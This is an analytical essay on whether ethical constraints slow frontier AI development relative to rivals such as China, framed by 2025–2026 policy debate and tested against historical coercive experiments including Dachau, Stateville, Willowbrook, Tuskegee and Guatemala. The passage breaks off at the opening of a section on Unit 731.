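# Do ethical constraints slow frontier capability development relative to unconstrained rivals?

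## The claim and the four premises it needs

Scientists, companies and governments often accept limits on how they gain knowledge and build technology. Medical researchers ask people for consent before experimenting on them, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test a new system for dangerous abilities before they release it. An ethical constraint is a limit that someone accepts for moral or safety reasons and that rules out something they could otherwise do. Critics argue that rivals may not accept the same limits, and that a country that waits, asks permission or refuses certain methods will then lose to one that does not. In 2025 and 2026, this became one of the main arguments against American rules for AI, with China as the rival.

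### Who makes the claim

Dario Amodei, who wanted safety rules, plainly endorsed the claim. He runs Anthropic, an American company that builds some of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, he gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Opponents of American AI bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He proposed restricting exports of advanced chips rather than dropping American limits, so that the American lead would grow and developers could use part of it to work on safety. Export controls would also hold back one of Anthropic's competitors, so he had an interest in the proposal. But his concession about speed weakened the case for rules he had some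 sympathy with.

The argument returned in September 2026, after Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would cost the country its edge, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the case for months. In May he called the American lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's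 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Johnson said that companies should slow down if they wanted to, and Bessent said in an interview that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). These remarks fit awkwardly with the rest of their position, because if slowing down lets China win the race, it does so whether Congress or a chief executive gives the order. Perhaps they assumed that a company can reverse its own decision faster than Congress can repeal a law, or that no company would really stop. Johnson also said that he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. At least in those remarks, then, he objected to making developers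 wait, not to every rule.

The argument predates the current generation of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, in which he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same warning to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who finds a similar concern in Beijing, where AI rules are "strategically lenient" so that domestic firms are not held back in the race.

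### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has written one of the more systematic replies to this position, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that a state should postpone or dilute oversight until it has an unassailable lead, because each month gained does more for national security than near-term oversight would by removing risks.

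Abiri argues that this strategy makes sense only if three assumptions hold. First, a burst of speed must turn into a durable lead. Second, oversight must take enough time or money to matter in the race. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption, a confusing label because it assumes that drag is high. Third, the security gained by arriving first must outweigh the new dangers that lightly governed AI creates.

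Abiri rejects all three. On durability, Abiri argues that AI techniques spread within months through openly released models, falling computing costs, leaks and researchers who change jobs. On drag, Abiri contends that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. On security, the essay lists harms a race would make worse, starting with machine-made disinformation, then biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually systems nobody can control.

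To show that Chinese developers do not work in a "wild west", Abiri reports that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory assessment. This is evidence that Chinese rivals face rules, but it also supports the worry that reviews can cause long delays. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, so the delay may have happened more because the procedure was new than because of review itself.

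Other critics question the motives behind the claim. Transformer documents how companies used the race with China to seek defence contracts, lighter regulation and public money. Chinese commentators also distrust the slowdown camp. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Such motives are a reason to check the claim carefully, but they do not make it false, since a lobbyist can be right about a rule's drawbacks.

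### Limits on methods, on use and on pace

Much of the dispute runs together limits that work in quite different ways.

A limit on methods restricts how people obtain knowledge. The standard example is the rule that research subjects must consent. If breaking the rule is the only way to learn a fact, people who follow the rule will not learn it, however much time and money they have.

A limit on use constrains what people do with a finished technology. In 2018 Google pledged not to use its AI for weapons, a promise it quietly dropped in early 2025, as Abiri notes. While the pledge stood, Google could still build models as capable as anyone's. It gave up one set of customers, and the pledge could affect its capabilities only indirectly, through lost revenue or experience.

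A limit on pace makes a developer wait. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined a United States two years ahead of China that uses six months of that lead to make its systems safe. The effect of this kind of limit is the easiest to quantify, because the delay and the lead are both measured in time. The lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, so if China keeps its pace, a lead of 24 months shrinks to 18. The checkpoints that Amodei proposed in September 2026 are also limits on pace.

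Political censorship and chip shortages can also slow a laboratory, but neither is an ethical constraint. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to adhere to "core socialist values", and a company that filters its chatbot's answers for that reason is protecting a government, not the public's safety. The same rules also demand security assessments, so one document can impose both censorship and ethical constraints. As for shortages, DeepSeek did not choose to limit its chip supply on moral grounds. It had about 50,000 advanced chips by Amodei's estimate, and American export controls aim to keep Chinese companies from buying a million.

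The separation matters for interpreting evidence. Suppose a Chinese laboratory with few safety rules trails an American one with many. If the Chinese laboratory trails because it lacks chips, the gap is not evidence that safety rules slow development only slightly. The rules may slow the American laboratory a lot, but less than the chip shortage slows the Chinese one.

### The argument, step by step

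In its full form the claim is an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Forbidden methods work. What the limit rules out would produce valid and useful knowledge or capability.
2. The constrained side has no substitute. It cannot reach the same result by permitted means in about the same time.
3. The rival's ruthlessness does not lower its own output.
4. The difference is large enough to decide the race.

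Therefore, a side that accepts ethical constraints will lose to a rival that accepts none.

"Methods" has to be read broadly enough to include skipping a required wait, which a limit on pace forbids, and pursuing a banned application, which a limit on use forbids.

The conclusion is a forecast, and it doesn't by itself justify dropping the limits. Someone could accept the forecast and still keep them, because some acts are wrong whatever the consequences or because, as Abiri objects, being first to develop an unsafe technology is not a victory.

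Premise 1 gains support when outsiders reproduce a forbidden experiment's result by other means, or when engineers and doctors come to rely on it. It loses support when the records show missing controls, invented data or findings that nobody could apply. For a limit on pace, the premise gains support if developers who skipped the safety checks had a working product sooner, and loses support if they had to withdraw and repair the product.

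Premise 2 can be tested by looking at researchers who kept the rules. If they reached the same result at about the same date, a substitute existed. If they worked on the same problem with similar resources but reached the result many years later, or never, the premise looks sound for that case.

Premise 2 therefore depends on a forbidden programme's counterfactual yield, which is the part of the valid and useful knowledge it produced that permitted methods would not have produced in about the same time. Suppose country A looks for the safe dose of a new antidote by testing it on prisoners without their consent, and has the answer in 12 months. Country B uses animals and then paid volunteers, and has the same answer in 15. A's programme yielded the dose, but its counterfactual yield is knowing the dose three months earlier. Had B finished in 11 months, the counterfactual yield would have been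 zero, although A's data would have been just as accurate. If volunteers could never safely take the doses that matter, the counterfactual yield might be the entire result. Historians can rarely observe counterfactual yield directly, so they have to estimate it from parallel programmes and independent discoveries, and such estimates are open to dispute.

Premise 3 concerns the rival's own laboratories. A government willing to coerce its subjects may also coerce its scientists, who can then emigrate, hide failures from their superiors or lose contact with colleagues abroad. Evidence of these effects counts against the premise. A ruthless programme would support it if the programme kept its best people, got honest reports from them and matched the output of freer laboratories with similar budgets.

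Premise 4 is a matter of size, and a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Let *g* be the counterfactual yield in months, *h* the months that the rival loses through its own ruthlessness, and *L* the constrained side's lead. The rival overtakes only if

*g* − *h* > *L*.

Together, premises 1 and 2 imply that *g* is above zero. Premise 3, taken strictly, means that *h* is zero, but the rival gains as long as *h* is smaller than *g*. In Amodei's example, *g* is 6 months and *L* is 24, so the United States stays ahead. If the two countries were level, *L* would be zero and the same six months would put China ahead, which is why he called an even match "a very bad dilemma". The sum counts every month equally, but an early month is worth more than a late one if the leader's technology speeds up its further research.

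The claim also needs overtaking to bring a lasting advantage (premise 4), but people disagree about what counts as winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, names two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or supplying the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Under that definition, a few months' delay at the frontier might matter less than price or availability. Evidence for premise 4 would be a race in which a gap about as large as the one the constraint causes gave one side a lasting advantage. Evidence against it would be a follower who caught up soon afterwards, or a gap that money, talent or computing power explains far better.

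### Three hard cases

Some safety techniques also make a product better. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, since AI systems can be made more reliable and customers pay for reliability. A technique that a purely selfish company would adopt anyway is not an ethical constraint, whatever its inventors intended, because it doesn't stop the company from doing anything it would otherwise do. Counting such techniques as constraints would make constraints seem to slow development less than they do. The report should count only the tests, delays and refusals that a rival indifferent to safety would skip. A law that requires a technique constrains only the companies that would not have used it otherwise.

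A censored laboratory with no safety rules is an unconstrained rival under the definitions above, even if censorship slows it badly, because censorship is not an ethical constraint. Its delays therefore don't show how much ethical constraints slow development. They may still bear on premise 3 when the government that waives consent rules also punishes scientists who report failed experiments.

The last case is a limit that both rivals share. It is still an ethical constraint and may slow the whole field, but it need not change who is ahead. Amodei made this point about Western companies, which "can all be brought under the same law", and doubted that anything similar could bind the United States and China. Officials have been less categorical. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI, yet thought that Presidents Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another". A day later,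 Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that Washington was willing to discuss such risks in its talks with Beijing. If one side cheats undetected, however, the limit binds only the other, and the four premises apply as before. The same rule can also affect rivals unequally. For example, a cap on computing power restricts a country very little if it already has few chips.

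### Constrained does not mean democratic

Democracy and ethical constraint are separate properties, though speakers who make the claim often treat the constrained side and the democratic side as one. Vice President J. D. Vance, for instance, described the AI race as a contest between "democratic and authoritarian models of governance". Democratic governments have funded experiments on people who never consented, and authoritarian governments also write safety rules, such as those requiring the assessment that Baidu's engineers had to wait for. Constraints can also change while the political system stays the same. Google, for example, made a pledge on weapons and later dropped it, and Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

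Comparing democracies with dictatorships does not isolate the effect of ethical constraints, because they also tend to differ in wealth, openness to immigrants and academic freedom (scholars' freedom to choose their questions, publish their results and exchange them with colleagues). If democracies produce better science, any of these could be the reason, and it would remain unknown how much asking for consent or waiting for a safety test slows research. Likewise, an authoritarian success might owe more to a large budget than to a lack of ethical constraints. A better comparison keeps the political system fixed, using two companies under the same government or one country before and after it adopts a rule.

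## What experiments on prisoners and patients produced

The requirement of consent rules out more research methods than most ethical limits do, and Nazi Germany ignored it more completely than most governments have. Its doctors could infect, freeze or suffocate concentration-camp prisoners, continue until they died and then dissect the bodies. If forbidden methods work (premise 1), these experiments should have produced results that are easy to find.

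### The freezing experiments at Dachau

The best documented of these programmes began because German pilots who came down in the English Channel during the Battle of Britain in 1940 and 1941 often died of cold. Some died half an hour or more after being rescued, and nobody could explain why. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in cold water, what clothing would give him more time and how best to rewarm him. It had little published research to draw on. Pozos, in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, reports finding no papers from the 1930s on how people respond to immersion hypothermia, a fall in core body temperature to 35°C or below caused by cold water.

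Sigmund Rascher, an air force doctor, had little standing as a scientist, but he had the support of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, which ran the camps. Rascher's partner, later his wife, was a friend of Himmler. In May 1941 Rascher wrote to Himmler to ask for prisoners, regretting that nobody had yet been able to test the effects of high altitude on "human material". Himmler agreed, and in the spring of 1942 Rascher began putting prisoners into a low-pressure chamber at Dachau, near Munich. He then moved on to freezing experiments. When other doctors raised religious objections, Himmler complained about them to an air force general and took responsibility for the experiments himself. But because Rascher was not a trained researcher, he had to work with two men who knew physiology, the Kiel professor Ernst Holzlöhner and a doctor named Finke.

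From 15 August 1942 the team lowered prisoners, some naked and others in flying suits and life jackets, into a tank of water cooled with ice to between about 2 and 12°C. The experimenters measured rectal, skin and sometimes stomach temperatures, listened to the heart with a special stethoscope, and tested blood and urine. They left some men in the water until they died. They took others out and tried to revive them with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, a cradle of light bulbs, massage, blankets or electrical heating of the heart. Rascher also forced women to lie naked against the chilled men. Holzlöhner and Finke took part until October, and Rascher continued alone until the following May.

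No one knows how many people were immersed in the tank. The surviving records document 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Walter Neff, Rascher's chief assistant, put the number of subjects at 280 to 300 and the deaths at 80 to 90.

The team reported that a suit lined with foam-producing chemicals delayed the fall in body temperature by at least an hour. Consciousness began to cloud at a core temperature of 31°C, and the heartbeat became irregular at around 30°C. The experimenters concluded that cold kills through its effect on the heart. A man's core temperature kept falling after he left the water, an effect now called afterdrop, which could explain the deaths after rescue. Drinking alcohol beforehand did not change the rate of cooling. Of the rewarming methods, a bath at 40 to 50°C worked best and blankets worked worst, while another person's body heat did little.

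The world learned of these experiments mainly through Leo Alexander, a US Army psychiatrist who investigated Nazi medicine in the summer of 1945. Distillations' *Leo Alexander's Unflinching Pursuit* (2020) recounts how German scientists told him for weeks that they knew of no human experiments, until he found the evidence in Himmler's private archive, which Allied troops had recovered from a cave. Alexander's report, *The Treatment of Shock from Prolonged Exposure to Cold, Especially in Water* (1945), described both the crimes and the findings, and the US Department of Commerce published it in 1946. Alexander was appalled by Rascher but impressed by the science. In a passage reproduced in NOVA Online's *Holocaust on Trial*, he wrote that the experimenters' final report met "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation", and he urged American air-sea rescue services to immediately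 adopt rewarming in hot water.

### What the animals had already shown

Alexander's advice supports premise 1 less strongly than it seems to, because German research on animals pointed to the same treatment as the experiments on prisoners at Dachau. He was an enemy officer with every reason to despise the prisoner experiments, and he still thought his own side should act on them at once. But his report contained 92 pages on the animal research and 62 on the prisoners.

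Georg August Weltz, a radiologist who ran the air force's institute for aviation medicine in Munich, had chilled guinea pigs and found that rapid rewarming saved more of them than slow rewarming. A Russian scientist had already reported the same result in 1894. Weltz published his findings in German journals and sent them to the navy. His colleague W. Lutz worked with pigs, which have little fur and so resemble people more closely. Their hearts stopped at a core temperature of 16°C, and Lutz could restart them with rapid warming, artificial respiration and electrical stimulation. The group also gave pigs alcohol and found that it did not help them retain heat.

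According to Pozos, German doctors had adopted rapid rewarming as the best treatment by 1942. If they did so before August 1942, the most celebrated result of the Dachau experiments added nothing to what they already knew. But there are reasons to doubt the date. Holzlöhner, Finke and Rascher opened their own report by stating that nobody knew whether to warm a rescued man slowly or quickly, which would be odd if the question had been settled. Weltz told Alexander that the navy had found his rapid rewarming method excellent, but when Alexander asked for case records of men treated with it, Weltz could produce only records of the older methods. He was also lying at the time about what he knew of human experiments.

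Even if the navy waited for the results from Dachau, it could have learned the answer within months by trying hot baths on some of the men its ships were already pulling out of the sea. These men needed treatment anyway, and nobody knew that the traditional treatment was safer. If the navy did wait, the prisoners' deaths brought the knowledge forward by perhaps one winter, although no one can now calculate the gain.

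Most of the other findings could also have been obtained in other ways. Pozos points out that the team could have safely cooled air force volunteers by 2 or 3°C and learned most of the same things, including how the suits compared. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (Mydske and Thomassen, 2020) credits the first description of afterdrop to James Currie, a British doctor of the late eighteenth century. F. Rein, a leading physiologist at Göttingen, sat through presentations of the Dachau data and saw no significant new findings in them. Rein disliked Rascher, but he also thought Weltz's animal research amateurish, so he was not simply defending a friend's work.

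Volunteers could not provide data on the last stage of hypothermia, from about 35°C down to death. The experimenters argued, reasonably, that warm-blooded animals regulate heat in different ways and that results from furry ones do not transfer safely to people. The case that the experiments produced substantial knowledge unavailable by other means therefore depends on whether their figures for deep hypothermia in humans are reliable.

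### The dispute over the data

In *Nazi Science* (1990), Robert Berger of Harvard Medical School found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility" in the Dachau hypothermia experiments and concluded that nobody should cite them. The Israeli science website Hayadan sets out the objections at some length.

The freezing experiments were poorly designed. The experimenters took no account of the prisoners' age or nutrition, although a starving man loses heat faster than a well-fed pilot. They had no set temperature or physical state at which to end an experiment. Their records did not show how many men went into the tank more than once, or how many were conscious. The victims' medical histories could also greatly affect the results. Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016), in *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, traced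 one victim, a priest named Leon Michałowski, whom doctors infected with malaria in August 1942 and subjected to the freezing experiments that October.

Berger was just as critical of the rewarming tests. Rascher compared seven methods without recording, for each, how cold the men were at the start, their condition or how long they had been out of the water. A method tried on warmer or healthier men would have looked better than it was. The team also failed to break down its cooling results by water temperature. It reported that temperatures between 2 and 12°C made no significant difference, but differences among the exhausted prisoners may have been large enough to hide the effect. No one on the team was a heart specialist, and its descriptions of irregular heartbeats were too vague for later doctors to interpret.

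Some of the reported numbers also conflict. Pozos gives the core temperature at death as 24.2 to 25.7°C, but also reproduces the experimenters' table of seven deaths, in which it ranges from 25.7 to 29.2°C. The times to death conflict even more. Cohen, in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, describes how Alexander came to doubt the work he had praised. In the official report to Himmler, prisoners died after 53 to 100 minutes, but in Rascher's laboratory notes they took between 80 minutes and five or six hours. A sea rescue crew that relied on the shorter times might stop searching while men were still alive.

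Rascher's character made his other findings harder to believe. When he tested a drug called polygal, he injected pus deep into the legs of untreated prisoners but gave treated prisoners less pus, nearer the surface. He and his wife presented other people's children to Himmler as their own. The SS later arrested the couple and killed them in April 1945. Cohen mentions a theory that Rascher embellished his cold-water findings because Himmler demanded results. Rascher also may not have fully controlled his records, because prisoners who worked as his assistants altered some of them in the hope of saving lives.

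Pozos has given the fullest defence of the data. Rascher did not work alone in the main phase, and the report to Himmler named Holzlöhner as its principal author. Holzlöhner presented the results to military doctors who needed accurate information. The small samples and lack of statistics were normal in 1942. Most importantly, some of the results match independent work. After the war an American researcher compared the Dachau cooling curves with data on US airmen who had survived in cold water, and the non-fatal part of the curves fell within the American range. In 1994 researchers mildly cooled volunteers and confirmed that body-to-body contact is a poor way to rewarm someone. Another study with volunteers confirmed that modest amounts of alcohol do not change how fast people cool.

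John Hayward, a Canadian biologist, went further and used the data. He tested survival suits for people who work on cold seas and extrapolated from Rascher's cooling curve to estimate how long a suit would protect someone close to death. "There is no other and will be no other in an ethical world," he said of the data. He knew the prisoners had been emaciated, but he trusted the curve because its nearly straight line matched what he saw at safer temperatures.

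The defenders' evidence is weak because independent researchers can confirm only the part of the curve that permitted methods also reach, where the experiments added little that could not have been learned without them. Below 35°C, where the prisoners' deaths might have produced unique data, there is much less to check the curve against. At best, a line that fits at 36°C may still fit at 30°C. Ethical medicine also produced some data in this range, because doctors began cooling patients as a treatment in the 1930s and 1940s, and surgeons later used hypothermia in heart operations. Anaesthetised patients are an imperfect substitute for people in the sea because they do not shiver, but their doctors recorded their ages and weights.

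Scientists' verdicts on the experiments have been less consistent than some quotations suggest. Andrew Ivy, the American physiologist who assessed them for the Nuremberg trials, wrote that they had added nothing significant to medical knowledge, but in a private letter of 1954 he credited them with some worthwhile results. Bad data can also do harm. Mydske and Thomassen found many papers that warned ambulance crews against actively warming hypothermic patients. Most of these papers cited no evidence. Mydske and Thomassen suspect that Rascher's claims about afterdrop and dangerous heart rhythms helped the warning persist, although doctors had given similar advice since the Napoleonic Wars.

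### The other camp experiments

The freezing experiments were a small part of the Nazis' coerced research. Weindling and colleagues linked camp records, compensation files and court papers to identify individual victims. They confirmed 15,754 and listed another 12,005 whose cases remained unproven. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died from the experimental procedures and 781 died or were killed afterwards. In a further 2,956 cases, researchers used the body of someone the regime had killed, often a psychiatric patient. Most victims survived, many with lasting injuries.

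Prestigious institutes and the national research fund took part in the experiments, and Weindling and colleagues reject the idea that the work was "pseudo-science" on the fringe of German medicine. They add that the experiments multiplied from 1942, and that those on treatments for tetanus, typhus and typhoid did so partly because German doctors realised that Allied military medicine was pulling ahead. At least in this field, the side with fewer scruples was already behind when it turned to coercion, and it did not catch up.

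American aviation researchers later referred to results from the high-altitude experiments, which used about 200 prisoners and killed around 80 of them. In DW's *Nazi human experiments still influence medicine today* (2025), the historian Herwig Czech said that people who had learned from camp experiments later contributed to aviation and to NASA's space medicine. But he judged the scientific value of this kind of research limited and, after decades of progress, now almost irrelevant. Researchers could also study the effects of altitude without killing people. Weltz had earlier given German pilots air with only 7% oxygen for five minutes to see who coped best, and none of them died.

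At Buchenwald, the SS doctor Erwin Ding infected prisoners with typhus to compare vaccines, and published the results. *Before thalidomide*, a history of the drug researcher Heinrich Mückter, describes how a reviewer in The Lancet noticed in 1943 that Ding knew the exact day several hundred people had caught the disease, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Knowing the date of infection is an advantage in a vaccine trial, and the American studies below had a similar one. But Ding's victims were neither healthy nor cooperative. Prisoner scientists in the same camp, including the biologist Ludwik Fleck, later described deliberately making useless typhus vaccine for the SS.

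Other experiments were poorly designed even on paper. Kurt Heissmeyer, who injected prisoners with live tuberculosis bacteria, did not accept that tuberculosis was infectious, and a German forensic expert later testified that he was ignorant of immunology. For the Dachau experiments on making seawater drinkable, *Erwin Deutsch, the Eppinger Clinic* gives 40 to 60 subjects in four groups, but historians still dispute the exact design and the number of deaths. Some of the men were desperately thirsty and sucked water from cleaning rags, so the doctors could not have known how much their subjects had drunk.

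The largest series of experiments concerned malaria. Claus Schilling, a respected specialist in his seventies, infected at least 1,091 prisoners at Dachau between 1942 and 1945 and treated them with different combinations of drugs. No malaria drug or vaccine in use today comes from this work. An American military court had him hanged. American doctors also infected prisoners with malaria in the same years, with very different results.

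### Malaria in American prisons

Malaria disabled hundreds of thousands of Allied troops in the Second World War. The available drugs could suppress the fever, but one species of the parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, lies dormant in the liver and causes relapses months later. The US Army needed a drug that would clear the parasite from the liver. From 1944, Alf Alving of the University of Chicago looked for one at Stateville, an Illinois penitentiary.

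In his experiments, infected mosquitoes bit a prisoner, who then fell ill. Doctors gave the prisoner a candidate drug and watched for a relapse over the following months. They used a South Pacific strain that relapses early and often, so they could soon tell if a drug had failed. More than 400 prisoners took part during the war, and research at the prison continued until the 1970s. One man died of a heart attack after several bouts of fever.

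This work produced some of the most useful results to come from ethically dubious research. It helped establish primaquine, which the army gave to soldiers returning from Korea in the early 1950s. Until regulators approved a related drug in 2018, primaquine was the only widely available medicine that prevented relapses. It also caused severe anaemia in some people, many of them black. Alving's group investigated why and discovered in 1956 that these people's red blood cells had an inherited lack of an enzyme called G6PD. Hundreds of millions of people have this deficiency, and doctors now test for it before they prescribe primaquine.

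How far the studies broke the rule of consent is debatable. The prisoners volunteered, signed forms and received some money. Many also hoped for earlier release, which a man serving a long sentence may find hard to refuse. Defence lawyers at Nuremberg cited Stateville to argue that American doctors were no better than the accused, and Ivy, testifying for the prosecution, insisted that the Stateville research had been ethical. American regulations have barred most research of this kind, including the method Alving used, since the late 1970s.

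The malaria research probably did not need prisoners. In Australia, an army research unit at Cairns infected several hundred soldiers who had volunteered, and showed that a daily dose of the drug atabrine could keep troops free of malaria attacks. Soldiers are also under authority, but they were not bargaining for their freedom. Thousands of American servicemen came home from the Pacific with relapsing malaria and wanted a cure, so some might have volunteered too. Today researchers deliberately infect paid volunteers with malaria and then treat them. Prisoners did have practical advantages, since they stayed in one place for months and could not catch malaria anywhere else. A trial on free volunteers would have lost some of them and taken longer, perhaps by a year or two, or by less because the government could have paid better.

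### Hepatitis at Willowbrook

The other strong case for premise 1 comes from Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, which housed thousands of children with intellectual disabilities in crowded, dirty wards where hepatitis spread constantly. From 1956 Saul Krugman, a New York University paediatrician, and his colleagues deliberately infected newly admitted children with the virus, using extracts from other patients' faeces or blood serum, and kept the children in a separate, cleaner unit. More than 700 children had passed through the unit by the early 1970s.

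One child at Willowbrook had hepatitis twice, and Krugman's team saved serum from each attack. When they gave the two samples to other children, the first caused illness after about a month and spread easily. The second caused illness after six weeks to more than three months, even in some children who had recovered from the first type. The samples, described in a 1967 paper, contained what doctors now call hepatitis A and hepatitis B. The experiments also showed that close contact could spread hepatitis B, which most doctors then associated with transfusions and dirty needles. Krugman later diluted the hepatitis B serum, boiled it for one minute and injected it into children. It no longer made them ill, and it prevented or weakened the disease in about two-thirds of those whom the team later exposed to the live virus. This was early evidence that a vaccine was possible.

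Other scientists used these results. In 1973, American researchers first saw the hepatitis A virus under an electron microscope. Their samples came from volunteers at the Joliet prison whom doctors had infected with the Willowbrook strain.

The parents had signed consent forms, but at one point overcrowding closed the rest of Willowbrook to new children while the hepatitis unit still had places. A family that could no longer cope at home hardly had a free choice. Krugman defended the work by arguing that nearly every child at Willowbrook would catch hepatitis anyway, and that his unit protected them from other infections. This may be true, but it weakens the scientific case for infecting anyone. If most new arrivals were going to fall ill within months, doctors could have taken regular blood samples, waited, and learned a good deal about both diseases. Without deliberate infection, though,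 they would not have known the exact date and dose, and knowing these made the Willowbrook results so clean.

Experiments on consenting adults could have supplied much of the rest. Volunteer experiments in Britain and the United States in the 1940s had already pointed to two kinds of hepatitis with different incubation periods. The decisive step towards a hepatitis B vaccine came from unrelated research. Baruch Blumberg, who was collecting blood samples from around the world to study inherited differences, reported an unfamiliar protein in 1965. Within three years researchers had tied it to hepatitis B, and in 1969 he and a colleague applied for a patent on a vaccine made from it. The trial that showed such a vaccine worked, published in 1980, enrolled 1,083 gay men in New York who had agreed to take part. Krugman's findings probably gave vaccine developers confidence a few years earlier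 than they would otherwise have had it, but they account for far less than the whole vaccine.

### Tuskegee and Guatemala

The US Public Health Service ran two studies of sexually transmitted disease that were at least as unethical as these and produced far less. From 1932 to 1972, its doctors followed 399 black men with syphilis and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama, near Tuskegee. They wanted to learn what untreated syphilis does to the body. They told the infected men that they had "bad blood", offered them free meals and burial money, and presented painful spinal taps as treatment. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the doctors tried to keep the men from getting it.

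Tuskegee had trained staff, government money and publications in medical journals, but it still failed as science. Many of the men had received some treatment at the start, and a number later obtained antibiotics elsewhere, so the data on untreated syphilis partly reflected inadequate treatment. The question had also been studied before. Between 1891 and 1910, when no good cure existed, a clinic in Oslo had withheld toxic mercury treatments from nearly 2,000 syphilis patients, and a Norwegian doctor had published their later histories in 1929. Once penicillin was available, knowledge of the untreated disease had little bearing on patient care. Men died because of the Tuskegee study, which added almost nothing to what doctors would have known without it.

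The Guatemalan experiments at least addressed an open question, which was how the armed forces could prevent infection after sex. In 1943 and 1944 the Public Health Service tried to give gonorrhoea to 241 consenting prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, but stopped because it could not infect them reliably. From 1946 to 1948 John Cutler, a doctor from that project, continued the work in Guatemala without his subjects' consent. His team exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid. They first paid infected sex workers to sleep with the men. When too few men became infected, they scraped the skin of the penis and applied bacteria directly. The records show some form of treatment for only about half of the people exposed.

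Cutler never published the main results. The historian Susan Reverby found his papers in a university archive decades later, and a US presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the work had been poor science as well as a grave wrong. The scraping defeated the purpose, because a wash that fails on broken skin might still work after ordinary sex. Even with permission to do anything, Cutler had not solved the problem that stopped the Indiana study. In the 1950s, he and others infected 62 volunteers at Sing Sing prison in New York with syphilis and treated them. Their results, published in 1956, included an estimate of how few bacteria are needed to cause the disease. Cutler therefore got more usable knowledge from men who had agreed to take part than from a much larger number of people who had not.

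### Why some of these studies worked

The productive studies had competent investigators, but so did some of the unproductive ones: Schilling was a recognised authority and Holzlöhner a professor. Alving and Krugman also had peers who could read their methods, ask for samples and repeat the work. By contrast, when Rascher applied to several universities for an academic post, most of the professors could not read his thesis because it was secret, and Cutler's results sat in boxes. Outside criticism does not guarantee good science, as Tuskegee's decades of published papers show, but without it a wrong number can go uncorrected for years.

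The subjects' health made as much difference. The men at Stateville were well fed and had no other serious disease, so when one of them relapsed, the likely cause was the parasite. The body of a starving prisoner at Dachau was a poor model of a German pilot's, and more measurement could not correct for that. Willing subjects also tell a doctor when their symptoms began, return for the next blood test and have no reason to falsify the chart. Alving and Krugman both stopped well short of killing their subjects, so they could follow the same person for months.

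These advantages are closely related to consent, even though neither Stateville nor Willowbrook obtained it properly. In the cases above, the useful results came from the programmes that broke the rule least, although Pozos is right that an unethical experiment can be sound science. Going further, to starvation, terror and death, let doctors study more extreme conditions but made their measurements less reliable. Premise 1 is therefore true of some forbidden methods. Premise 2 is harder to defend, because volunteers, patients or animals could have supplied most of the useful results within a few years.

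We cannot tell from a few famous scandals how often coercive experiments produce useful results. People remember Dachau and Tuskegee because of what was done there, and nobody has drawn a random sample of unethical experiments. A successful experiment that stayed secret would not appear in this history. Weapons research is the most likely place to find one, since the armies that paid for programmes such as Japan's Unit 731 had reasons to hide their successes as well as their crimes.

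## What secret biological weapons programmes gained

Japan and the Soviet Union each built a large secret biological weapons programme, and each ignored a different limit that the United States kept. Japanese army doctors broke a limit on methods by killing prisoners in experiments in the 1930s and 1940s, while their American counterparts worked mainly with animals. The Soviet Union broke a limit on use when it expanded its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had given up such weapons and while both countries were signing a treaty against them.

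### Unit 731

Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor with a doctorate in microbiology, took up biological weapons after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war. He persuaded his superiors that the weapons would be cheap and could cause enormous casualties. To develop them quickly he wanted to experiment on people, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria, in north-east China, gave him somewhere to do it. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes the small secret unit that began work there in 1933 as a feasibility study. About ten doctors were to find out whether human experiments were possible in Manchuria and would produce useful results.

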